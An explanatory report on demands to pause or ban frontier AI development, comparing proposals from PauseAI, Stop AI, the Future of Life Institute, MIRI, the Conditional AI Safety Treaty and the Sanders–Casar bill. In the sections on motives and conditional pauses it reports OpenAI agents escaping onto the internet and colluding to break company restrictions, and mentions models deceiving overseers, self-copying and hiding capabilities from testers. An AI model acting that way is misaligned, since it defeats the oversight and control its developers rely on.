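# What Pause Activists Demand: Moratorium, Conditional Pause, Treaty or Permanent Ban

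## The parts of a demand to stop AI, and the groups that make one

Since 2023, campaign groups, some AI researchers and a few members of the US Congress have asked governments or AI companies to stop building more capable artificial intelligence. Their demands differ. A pause, or moratorium, is a halt to a defined kind of AI development that ends on a set date or when some condition is met. A ban has no end date, though it may include a condition for lifting it. A permanent ban has neither. A treaty is a way to get many countries to adopt the same limit, whether a pause or a ban. During 2026, AI companies and their staff also began using a milder term, "pacing", for deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it.

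### How companies build a frontier model

Most of the demands concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Each is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the developer feeds the network enormous amounts of text, code and other data, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the network better at predicting what comes next. Pretraining can take months and gives the model broad knowledge and a command of language. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a faulty program. A grader scores the results, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer then tests the model and offers it to customers, who may chat with it or use it as an agent that carries out long tasks on a computer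 with little supervision.

A limit can apply at any of these stages. A rule against training prevents a company from building a model, while a rule against release still lets the company build it and use it internally.

All the stages run on computing power, or compute. AI chips are processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel, and developers install them by the tens of thousands in data centres. The effort behind a model is usually measured by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. A run of 10^25 FLOP, a figure that recurs in this debate, is ten million billion billion operations. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip released in 2022, does roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, 10,000 H100s would take about a month to complete the run.

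Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals published since 2023 and found that most rest on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Compute appeals to people drafting rules because models tend to become more capable as training compute grows, and because chips are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain, so outsiders have some hope of counting them. The link between compute and capability is only an observed pattern, though, and specialists disagree about whether to count pretraining alone or later stages as well.

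Many of the campaigners want to prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI usually means a system about as capable as people across most mental tasks. Superintelligence usually means one that far surpasses them, but the texts set different thresholds for it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release from the Future of Life Institute, defines it as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of the bill they announced in September 2026, includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is close to what others call AGI. The difference could determine whether a ban covers products already on sale. On the day the bill was announced,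 OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

### Why campaigners want a halt

Most of the demands come from a fear that companies will lose control of AI by building systems that pursue aims nobody intended and that nobody can correct or shut down. Training rewards results, so developers shape a model's behaviour without writing its goals, and they have no dependable way of finding out afterwards what those goals are. Alignment means making a system's goals and conduct match what people intend, and present methods for it are imperfect. A weak model that is misaligned does limited harm, but a system that plans better than people do, and that can deceive its overseers or copy itself elsewhere, might prevent them from correcting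 it. Experts disagree about how likely or how near this is, as Scholefield and colleagues note, but some think it could end in human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests alignment methods, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, in a September 2026 post that appears on Irreplaceable's campaign page, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*. Politicians point to incidents instead. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet by themselves and worked together to break the company's restrictions, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Such an incident is good evidence that a developer's safeguards can fail, but much weaker evidence about extinction, the case for which rests mainly on the argument about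 more capable systems.

Groups also have other motives, and for some these come first. Irreplaceable, the advocacy organisation behind the Freeze AI campaign, tells supporters that AI companies are destroying jobs, harming the climate and surveilling communities. It plans to build a movement starting from anger over data centres, electricity bills and layoffs. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a 2026 declaration from Stop the Race to Replace Humans, warns of machines displacing people in most jobs and as caregivers and companions, and of power gathering in unaccountable institutions. Sanders speaks of a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" deciding the future of humanity.

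Activists have different motives for wanting to stop AI, which affects what would count as success. Proof that a model is safe would address the fear of losing control but would not help a worker whose job it takes. Scholefield and colleagues exclude labour markets, the environment and global inequality from their review, saying that the treaty proposals they discuss do not directly apply to these problems.

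### Six parts of a demand

To work as a rule, a demand has to specify what it forbids, whom it binds, what triggers the limit, how compliance is checked, what the penalty is for a breach, and what lifts the limit.

The first two parts are what a demand forbids and whom it binds. A demand may forbid training, release, or all work towards a certain kind of system, and it may leave narrow tools alone. For instance, PauseAI (2024), the proposal of an international protest movement, exempts image recognition for diagnosing cancer. A demand may bind a few companies, everyone in one country, or every state that signs a treaty. Binding more parties weakens the objection that rivals outside the agreement will race ahead, but it also makes agreement harder to reach.

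The two main kinds of trigger are compute thresholds and capabilities. Developers can estimate training compute before a run begins, so a compute threshold can block a model before it is trained. A capability, such as helping someone design a weapon, is more closely tied to the actual danger, but it may show up only in tests of a finished model. The term "conditional pause" can mean either a "pause until," which starts at once and lasts until a condition is met, or a "pause if," which starts only when a warning sign appears. Anthropic's 2023 promise to stop scaling up its models if its safeguards couldn't keep up was a "pause if."

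Verification, or checking compliance, can mean tracking chips, inspecting data centres, monitoring electricity use or protecting whistleblowers. Campaigners give penalties less attention than any other part of a demand. The exception is the Sanders–Casar bill, which includes prison terms of up to 20 years and, for companies, a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

The last part of a demand is the release condition, which sets out what must be true before the limit ends and who decides whether it is. The Future of Life Institute wants a prohibition on superintelligence to stay until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, but its statement doesn't name a body to judge whether either exists. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a new federal agency would judge whether the conditions for ending its temporary pause had been met. PauseAI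 accepts that the alignment problem may have no solution, in which case its pause would amount to a permanent ban.

### The groups compared

PauseAI is separate from PauseAI US, which has its own leaders and approach (da Rui and Fournes, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*). Stop AI is a protest group that wants OpenAI closed. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014, organised the best-known pause letter and the later statement on superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, has drafted an international agreement. ControlAI campaigns among legislators. Its row below is based on Scholefield and colleagues' description of the treaty proposals that its founder, Andrea Miotti, published with Akash Wasil in 2023.

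The Freeze AI coalition formed around a national walkout on 20 October 2026. Irreplaceable lists eighteen partners, including a nurses' union, climate groups, Public Citizen and Stop the AI Race. Stop the AI Race pressures the AI companies directly and shares the coalition's row here. *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), a notice for an organising workshop at MIT, gives the coalition's release condition.

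A dash means that the demand in its short form has nothing on the point.

| Demand | What it forbids | Whom it binds | Trigger | Checks | Penalty | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI, October 2024 | Training general AI more powerful than GPT-4 | All UN members, with single countries urged to start now | 10^12 parameters, 10^25 FLOP, or expected capability beyond GPT-4 | Chip tracking, inspections, whistleblowers | — | Guaranteed safety and democratic control |
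| Stop AI, text in circulation in 2025 | Development of AGI | All AGI projects, through governments | Any work towards AGI | — | — | Nothing |
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No party named | AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks | — | — | Scientific consensus on safety and control, and public support |
| MIRI, draft of November 2025 | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | A coalition of states led by the US and China | A ceiling on training compute | Tracking of chips and of their use | — | Ability to go ahead without the dangers |
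| ControlAI's founder, 2023 | Training above a cap, except in one international consortium | States that join the treaty | 10^21 FLOP for regulation, 10^24 for the consortium | Developers must supply evidence of safety | — | States review the threshold yearly |
| Freeze AI coalition, with Stop the AI Race, October 2026 | AI development | US developers, through Congress | Starts at once | — | — | A plan for safety, public oversight and shared benefits |
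| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Superintelligence permanently, advanced AI temporarily | Any person or entity | Human-level ability across many tasks, or capacity to disempower humanity | A federal agency monitors models at every stage | Prison, "corporate death penalty" | For the ban, nothing; for the pause, a working regulator with rules |

Demands written for petitions or placards leave out the most detail, partly on purpose. Maxime Fournes of PauseAI writes that a movement needs one clear, concrete demand to gather around. He also values the pause partly as a way to build support for other policies, since he says people who come to understand the danger will back those too. That is a fair account of how campaigns work, but it leaves legislators with most of the drafting still to do. Even the bill's summary, which defines superintelligence, does not define "advanced AI", the thing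 the bill would pause.

The Freeze AI coalition's slogan and schedule differ more than any other group's. Its banner reads "Freeze AI Now", but Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* aims for federal legislation in 2029 and binding rules by 1 January 2030, which may be too late by the coalition's own account of the danger.

### From the 2023 letter to autumn 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on AI labs to stop training anything stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months or longer. By October 2024 PauseAI was asking for a pause with no fixed end, under a treaty. The institute's October 2025 statement targeted superintelligence instead of the next large model, and the 2026 declaration against "reckless AI" repeats its wording almost exactly. On 25 March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on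 AI data centres. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, presents it as a pause on AI development. In July an open letter from AI company employees asked for tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules, Fortune (2026) reported; thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories and quotes Anthropic's endorsement. Sanders and Casar announced their bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, and nine days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improvement in AI models. The two lawmakers unveiled the bill on 23 September, as technology executives were urging the United Nations to act, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. President Trump had told the UN General Assembly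 that week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. On 20 October the Freeze AI protesters, some of them outside OpenAI's headquarters, called on Congress for a freeze and more careful regulation, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

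## Temporary and conditional pauses

Campaigners have proposed three kinds of pause. The 2023 open letter called for a six-month halt, PauseAI calls for a "pause until", and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposes a "pause if", under which development continues unless inspectors judge a model too risky.

### The six-month pause

By 29 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's letter had more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and AI researcher Yoshua Bengio (Kahn 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). They asked every AI lab to immediately and verifiably stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. Labs could keep refining their existing systems.

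The signatories wanted labs and academics to use those six months to write shared safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. They wanted governments to set liability rules, pay for more safety research, find ways to mark AI-generated content, and create regulators able to track advanced AI and the data centres behind it. Few legislatures could finish even one of these tasks in half a year. The signatories also said that labs should build more powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. Taken strictly, this condition made six months a minimum. But they did not say who would decide when it was met, how a model's power would be defined, or how verification would work. The pause also applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4, so other companies could still have trained models up to that level, and it would at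 first have held back OpenAI more than its rivals.

No leading lab paused, and no government intervened. The six months ended in September 2023, and three years later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of deep learning, had said at the outset that the moratorium couldn't realistically be carried out without government enforcement, which he also opposed as anti-competitive and a terrible precedent. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, rejected the letter's premise. She wrote that the harms had never come from AI being "too powerful" and pointed to concentrated power and damage to the environment. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected that the letter would benefit the companies it was meant to regulate.

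Some people who fear advanced AI also came to regret the letter. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the commentator thezvi recalls declining to sign it but being glad it existed, and now calls that reaction a mistake. In thezvi's view, the letter weakened the Center for AI Safety's statement on AI risk, and opponents have used the letter for years to mock anyone who warns about future systems, including people who never wanted a pause in 2023. This is one person's impression and would be hard to test. The Future of Life Institute has since turned to other measures. Its *AI Threat Prevention Act*, proposed on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before companies use or deploy AI systems, and would ban the most dangerous ones.

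### PauseAI's proposal

In the October 2024 version of its proposal, PauseAI asked for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. A treaty would create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Developers would need the new agency's approval for deployments and for any training run above a certain size, and the agency would hold regular meetings on the progress of safety research. PauseAI suggests a threshold of one billion parameters, which is so low that the agency would have to license university projects as well as frontier models. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters.

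A stricter rule would apply to general AI beyond GPT-4's level, which PauseAI defines by parameter count, training compute (10^25 FLOP) or expected capability. Developers could train such models only if "their safety can be guaranteed", with oversight during each training run. The guarantee has to come before training, when there is no finished model to test, so the evidence would have to come from theory or experiments on smaller systems. PauseAI does not say what would count as a guarantee.

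Deployment would require a separate test, in which independent testers find none of the dangerous capabilities on a list that PauseAI expects to change as AI improves. PauseAI says evaluations alone are not enough. Its condition for release also includes strong democratic control over any safe system that developers build, because it considers superintelligence too powerful for a single company or country to control.

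The longer a pause with no end date waits for its release condition to be met, the more of computer science it has to cover, because algorithms and chips keep improving. PauseAI expects that training a potentially superintelligent model may one day cost a few thousand dollars or less, perhaps on consumer hardware. It therefore wants governments to consider restricting chip improvements and the publication of more efficient training algorithms, alongside smaller measures on copyright and liability.

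In February 2025 PauseAI began calling the pause "temporary" and changed its headline demand to cover "the most powerful general AI systems" instead of naming GPT-4. The capability test became an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GPT-4 had scored 86.4%, so the threshold hardly changed, but regulators can check a benchmark score more easily than they can compare two models' general ability. A developer would still have to predict the score before training. PauseAI also changed how it wanted the pause to be agreed. In October 2024 it had wanted a summit to produce a treaty that every UN member would sign. By February it noted that three summits had produced nothing binding, and it asked for a faster process that no single country could veto.

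The April 2026 version has a different kind of veto. PauseAI now calls its agency the AI Safety Agency, and would let a large enough coalition of countries block the deployment of a superhuman AI system, even a safe one, if they object to the instructions or values its developer gave it. This veto provides the mechanism for "democratic control" that the two earlier versions lacked.

PauseAI's charter, dated ten days earlier, sets a looser condition for ending the pause. PauseAI (2026) calls for a pause "until binding international safety standards are in place" and adds that it is not asking for AI development to stop permanently. If governments agreed on binding standards within a few years but alignment remained unsolved, training would stay paused under the proposal, but it could resume under the charter unless the standards themselves required guaranteed safety. Da Rui and Fournes, writing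 for PauseAI in 2026, say nobody should build superintelligence "until or unless" people know how to keep it safe. They describe the pause as an instrument and say they would back a better instrument if one emerged.

### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, introduced its treaty in a 2024 Time essay, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*. Two of its researchers and a co-author worked out the provisions in the 2025 review by Scholefield and colleagues. The treaty would give the main role to AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and already exist in several countries.

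The institutes would set a compute threshold and revise it over time. Any developer training a model above the threshold would have to let public testers examine it at intervals during development, with at least some access to its inner workings. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, whether from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, the treaty's member states would have to ensure that its development paused. Accredited private auditors could check the developer's security and management. The treaty would ideally cover military models, and it would have to include both the United States and China to be effective. Unlike several rival proposals, it does not exempt an international research laboratory.

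The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out!* says the institutes would judge the risk, but states would be ultimately responsible for enforcement. A government whose own company led the field would therefore have to halt that company based on the findings of a network that included foreign institutes.

An earlier proposal for a conditional pause, *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), relied more on the companies. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause if a model failed. The paper described four versions. In the mildest, only public pressure would push developers to pause. In the second, developers would agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a shared auditor would test all their models, and every developer would pause if one model failed. In the strictest, the law would require both testing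 and pausing. A major obstacle was antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. A treaty could avoid much of that problem because governments would order the pause.

### What could count as proof of safety

Somebody has to establish either that AI is safe enough for training to resume (a "pause until") or that a model is safe enough to continue (a "pause if"). The proposals offer several standards of proof.

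The strictest standard is a mathematical proof, which is one way to read PauseAI's "guaranteed". Engineers can prove that some small pieces of software will always behave as specified. To do the same for a frontier model, they would need a precise mathematical definition of harm to people and a proof that covered every situation the model might meet. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, whose treaty proposals Scholefield and colleagues review, would ideally have developers prove that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions, but they acknowledge that developers cannot do this in practice.

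A safety case is a less demanding condition. It is a structured argument in which the developer identifies hazards, works out how each could cause harm, and presents evidence that its precautions keep the risk below a regulator's limit. The UK's AI Security Institute has worked on trial versions with two frontier labs and several research groups. The first one it published covers cyberattacks and relies on inability, meaning that the model is considered safe in that respect because it cannot mount a serious attack. Marie Buhl and colleagues suggest that safety cases may rest on such arguments in the short term. This is a problem for a "pause until" because the argument fails once a model becomes capable of the harm, and the pause is meant for such models. A developer would then have to show that a system able to do harm would not do it, which brings back the alignment problem.

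The tests behind a safety case are also unreliable. Small changes to a prompt can alter the results considerably, and nobody can list every way an AI might cause harm. The UK institute has said that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

Regulators could instead set a numerical ceiling on risk, as they do for nuclear power. Scholefield and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal that damage to a reactor's core should occur less than once in 10,000 years of operation. A country with 100 reactors at that limit would expect one such accident per century. Evan Hubinger puts the risk of human extinction above 10% within a decade. Spread evenly, that is at least 1% a year, or at least 100 times the reactor limit, for a far worse outcome. If he is anywhere near right, frontier development would exceed any ceiling the public would accept in other industries. But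 his figure is a personal judgement, whereas nuclear engineers can draw on equipment failure rates and decades of operating experience. Legislators could set a legal ceiling for AI, but nobody can yet measure whether a model meets it.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence makes broad scientific consensus a condition for lifting its proposed prohibition. Such a consensus might form even without a single decisive test, because scientists can weigh many kinds of evidence together. Climate negotiators have the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to report where scientists agree. Scholefield and colleagues describe two possible counterparts for AI, a UN scientific panel and the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. Either could report a consensus but could not supply the evidence needed to form one.

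Even good evidence about one model might not be enough. The Time essay argues that one friendly AI doesn't necessarily stop unfriendly ones. It adds that people have not agreed which values a superintelligence should have, and that alignment research has moved much more slowly than AI itself. If so, "alignment is solved" is a poor release condition on its own, and the judge would also have to consider what happens when a less careful developer builds the next system.

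### Who judges, and who has to prove what

Developers know their models best, and some say they can draw out abilities that outside testers would miss. But they also stand to gain or lose a lot of money depending on the results. Public institutes don't have that conflict, but each may be cleared to examine only models built in its own country. A treaty would then depend on American and Chinese testers accepting each other's results.

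The Sanders–Casar bill mostly avoids the question of how to prove that models are safe, since its pause ends once the new regulator is running with clear rules. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Bernie Sanders's office also lists a process for reviewing models as a condition. Anyone can check whether an agency exists and has published rules, but a government could end the pause early by approving weak rules or prolong it by leaving the agency unstaffed. Meeting the condition also would not show that any particular model was safe.

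Tests often don't settle whether a model is dangerous, so the burden of proof matters a great deal. Luca Righetti, a researcher whose argument Scholefield and colleagues summarise, assumes that policymakers will have to prove a model dangerous. He argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, since answering questions about biology is very different from helping a novice make a weapon. He therefore wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers prove safety, as is common in other high-risk industries, so inconclusive evidence would stop training that could continue under the burden Righetti assumes.

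The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is ambiguous about who bears the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But states have to pause development only if the institutes determine that the risk is unacceptable, which puts the burden on the institutes. The treaty does not specify what happens when the institutes are neither convinced that a model is safe nor sure that it is dangerous, and given the current state of testing, this could be true of many models.

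### Pauses that never end, and pauses that never start

As PauseAI acknowledges, its "pause until" becomes a permanent ban if alignment proves unsolvable. The same would happen if a safe system were possible but nobody could prove it safe, or if a coalition of countries kept using the veto in the 2026 version. Calling the pause temporary is therefore a prediction that research and politics will allow it to end, which the rule itself does nothing to bring about.

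The length of a conditional pause depends heavily on the chance of meeting the condition each year. If researchers had a 5% chance in any given year, the pause would last 20 years on average, with about a 36% chance of lasting longer than that. If the condition were impossible to meet, the pause would never end. People living under the pause might be unable to tell these two cases apart for the first few decades.

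The pause could also lower the chance of success by blocking research that requires powerful models. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* answers that the agency could approve certain training runs. That would allow some research, but the agency would need a way to judge whether an experimental run was safe before anyone had solved the general problem.

A "pause if" can fail by never starting. It starts only if testers look for the right capability, they test while the model has it, the model doesn't hide it, the institutes agree that the result is serious, and a government acts. If each of these five steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would work only about 59% of the time. OpenAI was slow to notice its own escaped agents in 2026, even though it had better access than any outside inspector would have.

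In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), Aaron Scher of MIRI argues for stopping early because nobody knows at what point AI development becomes dangerous. He adds that some rival plans, such as having US companies race ahead of China, leave only a couple of months to solve every safety problem. His argument is strong if the first dangerous system might be impossible to stop, but weaker if danger grows gradually, since testers would then have several chances to notice it.

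The best case for waiting is political. Scholefield and colleagues think that people may respond only to evidence of concrete harm, and they recommend requiring companies to report incidents. On this view, a visible accident would provide both the warning sign and the public support for a halt. This would work only if the accident were bad enough to change minds and governments could still recover and act.

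### The Freeze AI demand

The Freeze AI campaign of October 2026 wants a "pause until" certain conditions are met, but gives very little detail. On its campaign page, Irreplaceable invites supporters to sign a demand headed "Freeze AI Now" and argues that the people, not the heads of technology companies, should decide the future of AI. News reports were slightly more specific. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) described the demand as a national freeze on AI development with greater public oversight, and KQED described it as a pause to give the public and Congress time to set guardrails. The coalition wants a plan for safety, public oversight and shared benefits, but gives no test for when the plan is good enough.

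Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded Irreplaceable, which launched in August 2026. Most of its eighteen partners work mainly on other causes. They include the nurses' union, Public Citizen, the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement, Voters of Tomorrow and Food & Water Watch. The page quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI on the dangers of AI, but neither is a backer. On 20 October activists rallied in 50 cities and college campuses, including about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Irreplaceable's longer-term plan is milder than the slogan. In 2028 it will ask politicians to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown", but it does not say how slow that would be.

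The model for the campaign is the nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s. As Lovely (2026) recounts in *Freeze AI!*, the defence analyst Randall Forsberg started it with a four-page call for the United States and the Soviet Union to halt all testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. She thought a simple demand on both countries would attract people who avoided technical arguments about particular weapons. In 1980 a freeze proposition won 59% of the vote in three Massachusetts state Senate districts that Ronald Reagan carried. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982, and later ballot measures went before roughly a third of the American electorate.

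Freeze AI copies the simplicity of Forsberg's demand but leaves out two important parts. Her freeze would have bound both superpowers, which answered the fear of falling behind, while Freeze AI is addressed to Congress. She also named the activities to halt, whereas "AI development" could mean anything from a frontier training run to a software update. Legislators would have to decide what the freeze covered before they could work out what would end it.

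### Whether the conditions can be moved

Opponents of a pause object that the conditions for lifting it are unfalsifiable, or that campaigners can move them indefinitely. No set of successful tests could strictly guarantee safety, so a sceptic could always ask for another. Vaguer conditions have the same problem. In September 2026, three state lawmakers called on AI companies to pace development "until safety research catches up", according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. It isn't obvious when safety research would have caught up, especially if the models keep improving.

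PauseAI responds to the charge of a hidden ban by noting that its proposal states outright that the pause may never end. Supporters of a pause can also point to Miotti and Wasil's comparison with other high-risk industries, where companies must provide evidence of safety before they go ahead. Reactor rules aren't considered unfalsifiable just because a regulator can refuse a licence. The comparison is a good defence of requiring evidence first, but the requirement works for reactors because the regulator publishes its standards in advance and engineers know how to test against them. Neither PauseAI's guarantee nor the coalition's plan for safety meets both conditions.

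The conditions of a "pause if" can also be changed. Under commercial pressure, governments could raise the level of risk that counts as unacceptable each time a profitable model approached it. Drafters could make either kind of pause harder to manipulate by specifying in advance what evidence counts, who judges it and a review date, and by requiring a vote of member states to change these terms. PauseAI's proposals of 2024 and 2025 contain no such rule.

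## Bans on general AI and superintelligence

A pause temporarily stops work that companies are already doing, while a ban usually covers something nobody has built yet, and its supporters may hope it lasts forever. Some bans would end once a condition is met, which makes them hard to tell apart from a "pause until". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, proposes such a ban, to last until AI development can go ahead without risks such as extinction and geopolitical instability.

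A permanent ban would stay in force until legislators repealed it, whatever researchers discovered about safety. In the United States, a later Congress could repeal it like any other law, so even a "permanent" ban depends on continued political support.

### Stop AI's permanent ban on AGI

Stop AI, which uses non-violent civil disobedience, wants governments to ban AGI forever. Its main reason is the risk of extinction, though the proposal it circulated in 2025 also mentions mass unemployment, the loss of purpose that would follow, and the danger to democracy. It argues that nobody should build AGI without proof that it will stay safe forever, and that no experiment can provide that proof.

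No experiment can provide such proof, but the same is true of almost everything people build. Engineers can't prove that a bridge will never collapse, but they build bridges because they can show that the risk is small and because they learn from the collapses that do happen. Stop AI could answer that nobody would be left to learn from extinction, so the acceptable risk should be far lower. That is a good reason to demand very strong evidence, but the case for a permanent ban also depends on the claim that the evidence could never be strong enough. Stop AI believes this, but its argument relies mostly on the same point about experiments.

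It also wants a new US agency to oversee AI, whose members would need to have expert knowledge of AI, have no stake in its development, and believe that controlling AGI is impossible. If researchers did find a way to control AGI, members chosen this way would probably be among the last to accept it.

Stop AI describes AGI as more intelligent and more economically productive than any single human in every domain, but its proposed ban has a much lower threshold, covering any general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4. The group argues that such a model can learn tasks nobody programmed it to do, possibly including AI research, which could let it improve itself and quickly become a superintelligence. Governments would shut down all work on these models, destroy the existing ones, and disband the companies or divisions that make them. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the ban would remove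 practically every leading chatbot now on sale.

Stop AI wants governments to start by destroying every neural network trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. It expects better algorithms to make that cap obsolete, so it wants to lower the cap to 10^12 FLOP. Governments would remove networks above the lower cap gradually to avoid an infrastructure collapse, although Stop AI says such a collapse would be better than human extinction.

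The lower figure appears to confuse a computer's speed with a total number of operations. Stop AI compares the cap to the power of Watson, the IBM computer that won Jeopardy! in 2011 and ran at 80 teraFLOPs, or 80 trillion operations per second. At that speed, Watson would have reached the cap in about an eightieth of a second. A standard image-recognition network from the mid-2010s took around 10^18 operations to train, a million times the cap. Stop AI says it wants to leave room for specialised tools, but this cap would eliminate nearly every neural network in use, including those that read medical scans. Mainly very small networks and software that doesn't use neural networks would remain.

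The surviving tools would also face restrictions. Members of a profession could vote to keep an AI tool out of their work to protect their jobs. Governments would ban AI in mass surveillance, and in fields such as insurance claims if biased errors outweighed the benefits. They would also outlaw AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and destroy whatever already exists. Stop AI itself warns that people can no longer tell what is real online, so it's hard to see how officials would find all this material.

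Stop AI hopes to win by getting 3.5% of the population, or about 12 million people in the United States, into active, peaceful protest. It takes this threshold from research on movements against tyrannical governments. As evidence that the public already agrees with it, the group cites 2023 polls by the AI Policy Institute, in which 72% of Americans wanted AI development to slow down and 63% wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence. These polls suggest support for some kind of limit, but not necessarily for having the government destroy ChatGPT.

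### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence statement of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The statement allows for the ban to end, although people often report it as permanent. The headline on thezvi's commentary more accurately described it as a call for not building superintelligence "for now".

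The institute's press release helps explain the confusion. In it, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, says that experts "want to ban it". The actor Stephen Fry calls superintelligence "a frontier too far", and the historian Yuval Noah Harari says it is "completely unnecessary", both of which sound like reasons never to build it. But Yoshua Bengio talks about what people must do "to safely advance toward superintelligence", and the computer scientist Stuart Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". People who hope for superintelligence someday could sign the same sentence as people who never want it. This helped the institute attract signatories as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, but it also made the demand easy to misread. The conditions are also demanding, and someone who doubts scientists will ever meet them might reasonably treat the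 ban as permanent.

Russell says the statement only asks for adequate safety measures, but this leaves out its second condition, public support. Even if scientists agreed that a superintelligence would be safe, the prohibition would stay in place as long as the public opposed building it, whether because of jobs, human dignity or anything else.

The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence" seems to come from subtracting that 5% from 100%, which would count people who were undecided or wanted only light regulation as opponents of a race. The 64% figure is better evidence, but it shows support for a ban that could be lifted once scientists agree,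 because the question included that condition.

In March 2026, Sanders quoted the statement in the findings of his data centre bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). When he and Casar wrote their superintelligence bill six months later, they left out the statement's conditions for lifting the ban.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit anyone from building or deploying superintelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill defines superintelligence as any system that either has better cognitive performance than a human in most domains or tasks, or could plan and bring about humanity's destruction or disempowerment.

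The bill would also pause work on "advanced AI", which the sponsors' first summary did not define. According to Stan, the section-by-section summary released with the bill defines it as any system trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would start immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

This could take years. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of its creation in 2002, but it absorbed 22 existing agencies, while an AI department would have to hire most of its experts from scratch. Federal rules commonly take a year or more to write. Few departments ever fill every post, so the pause could end only if "fully staffed" were defined more loosely.

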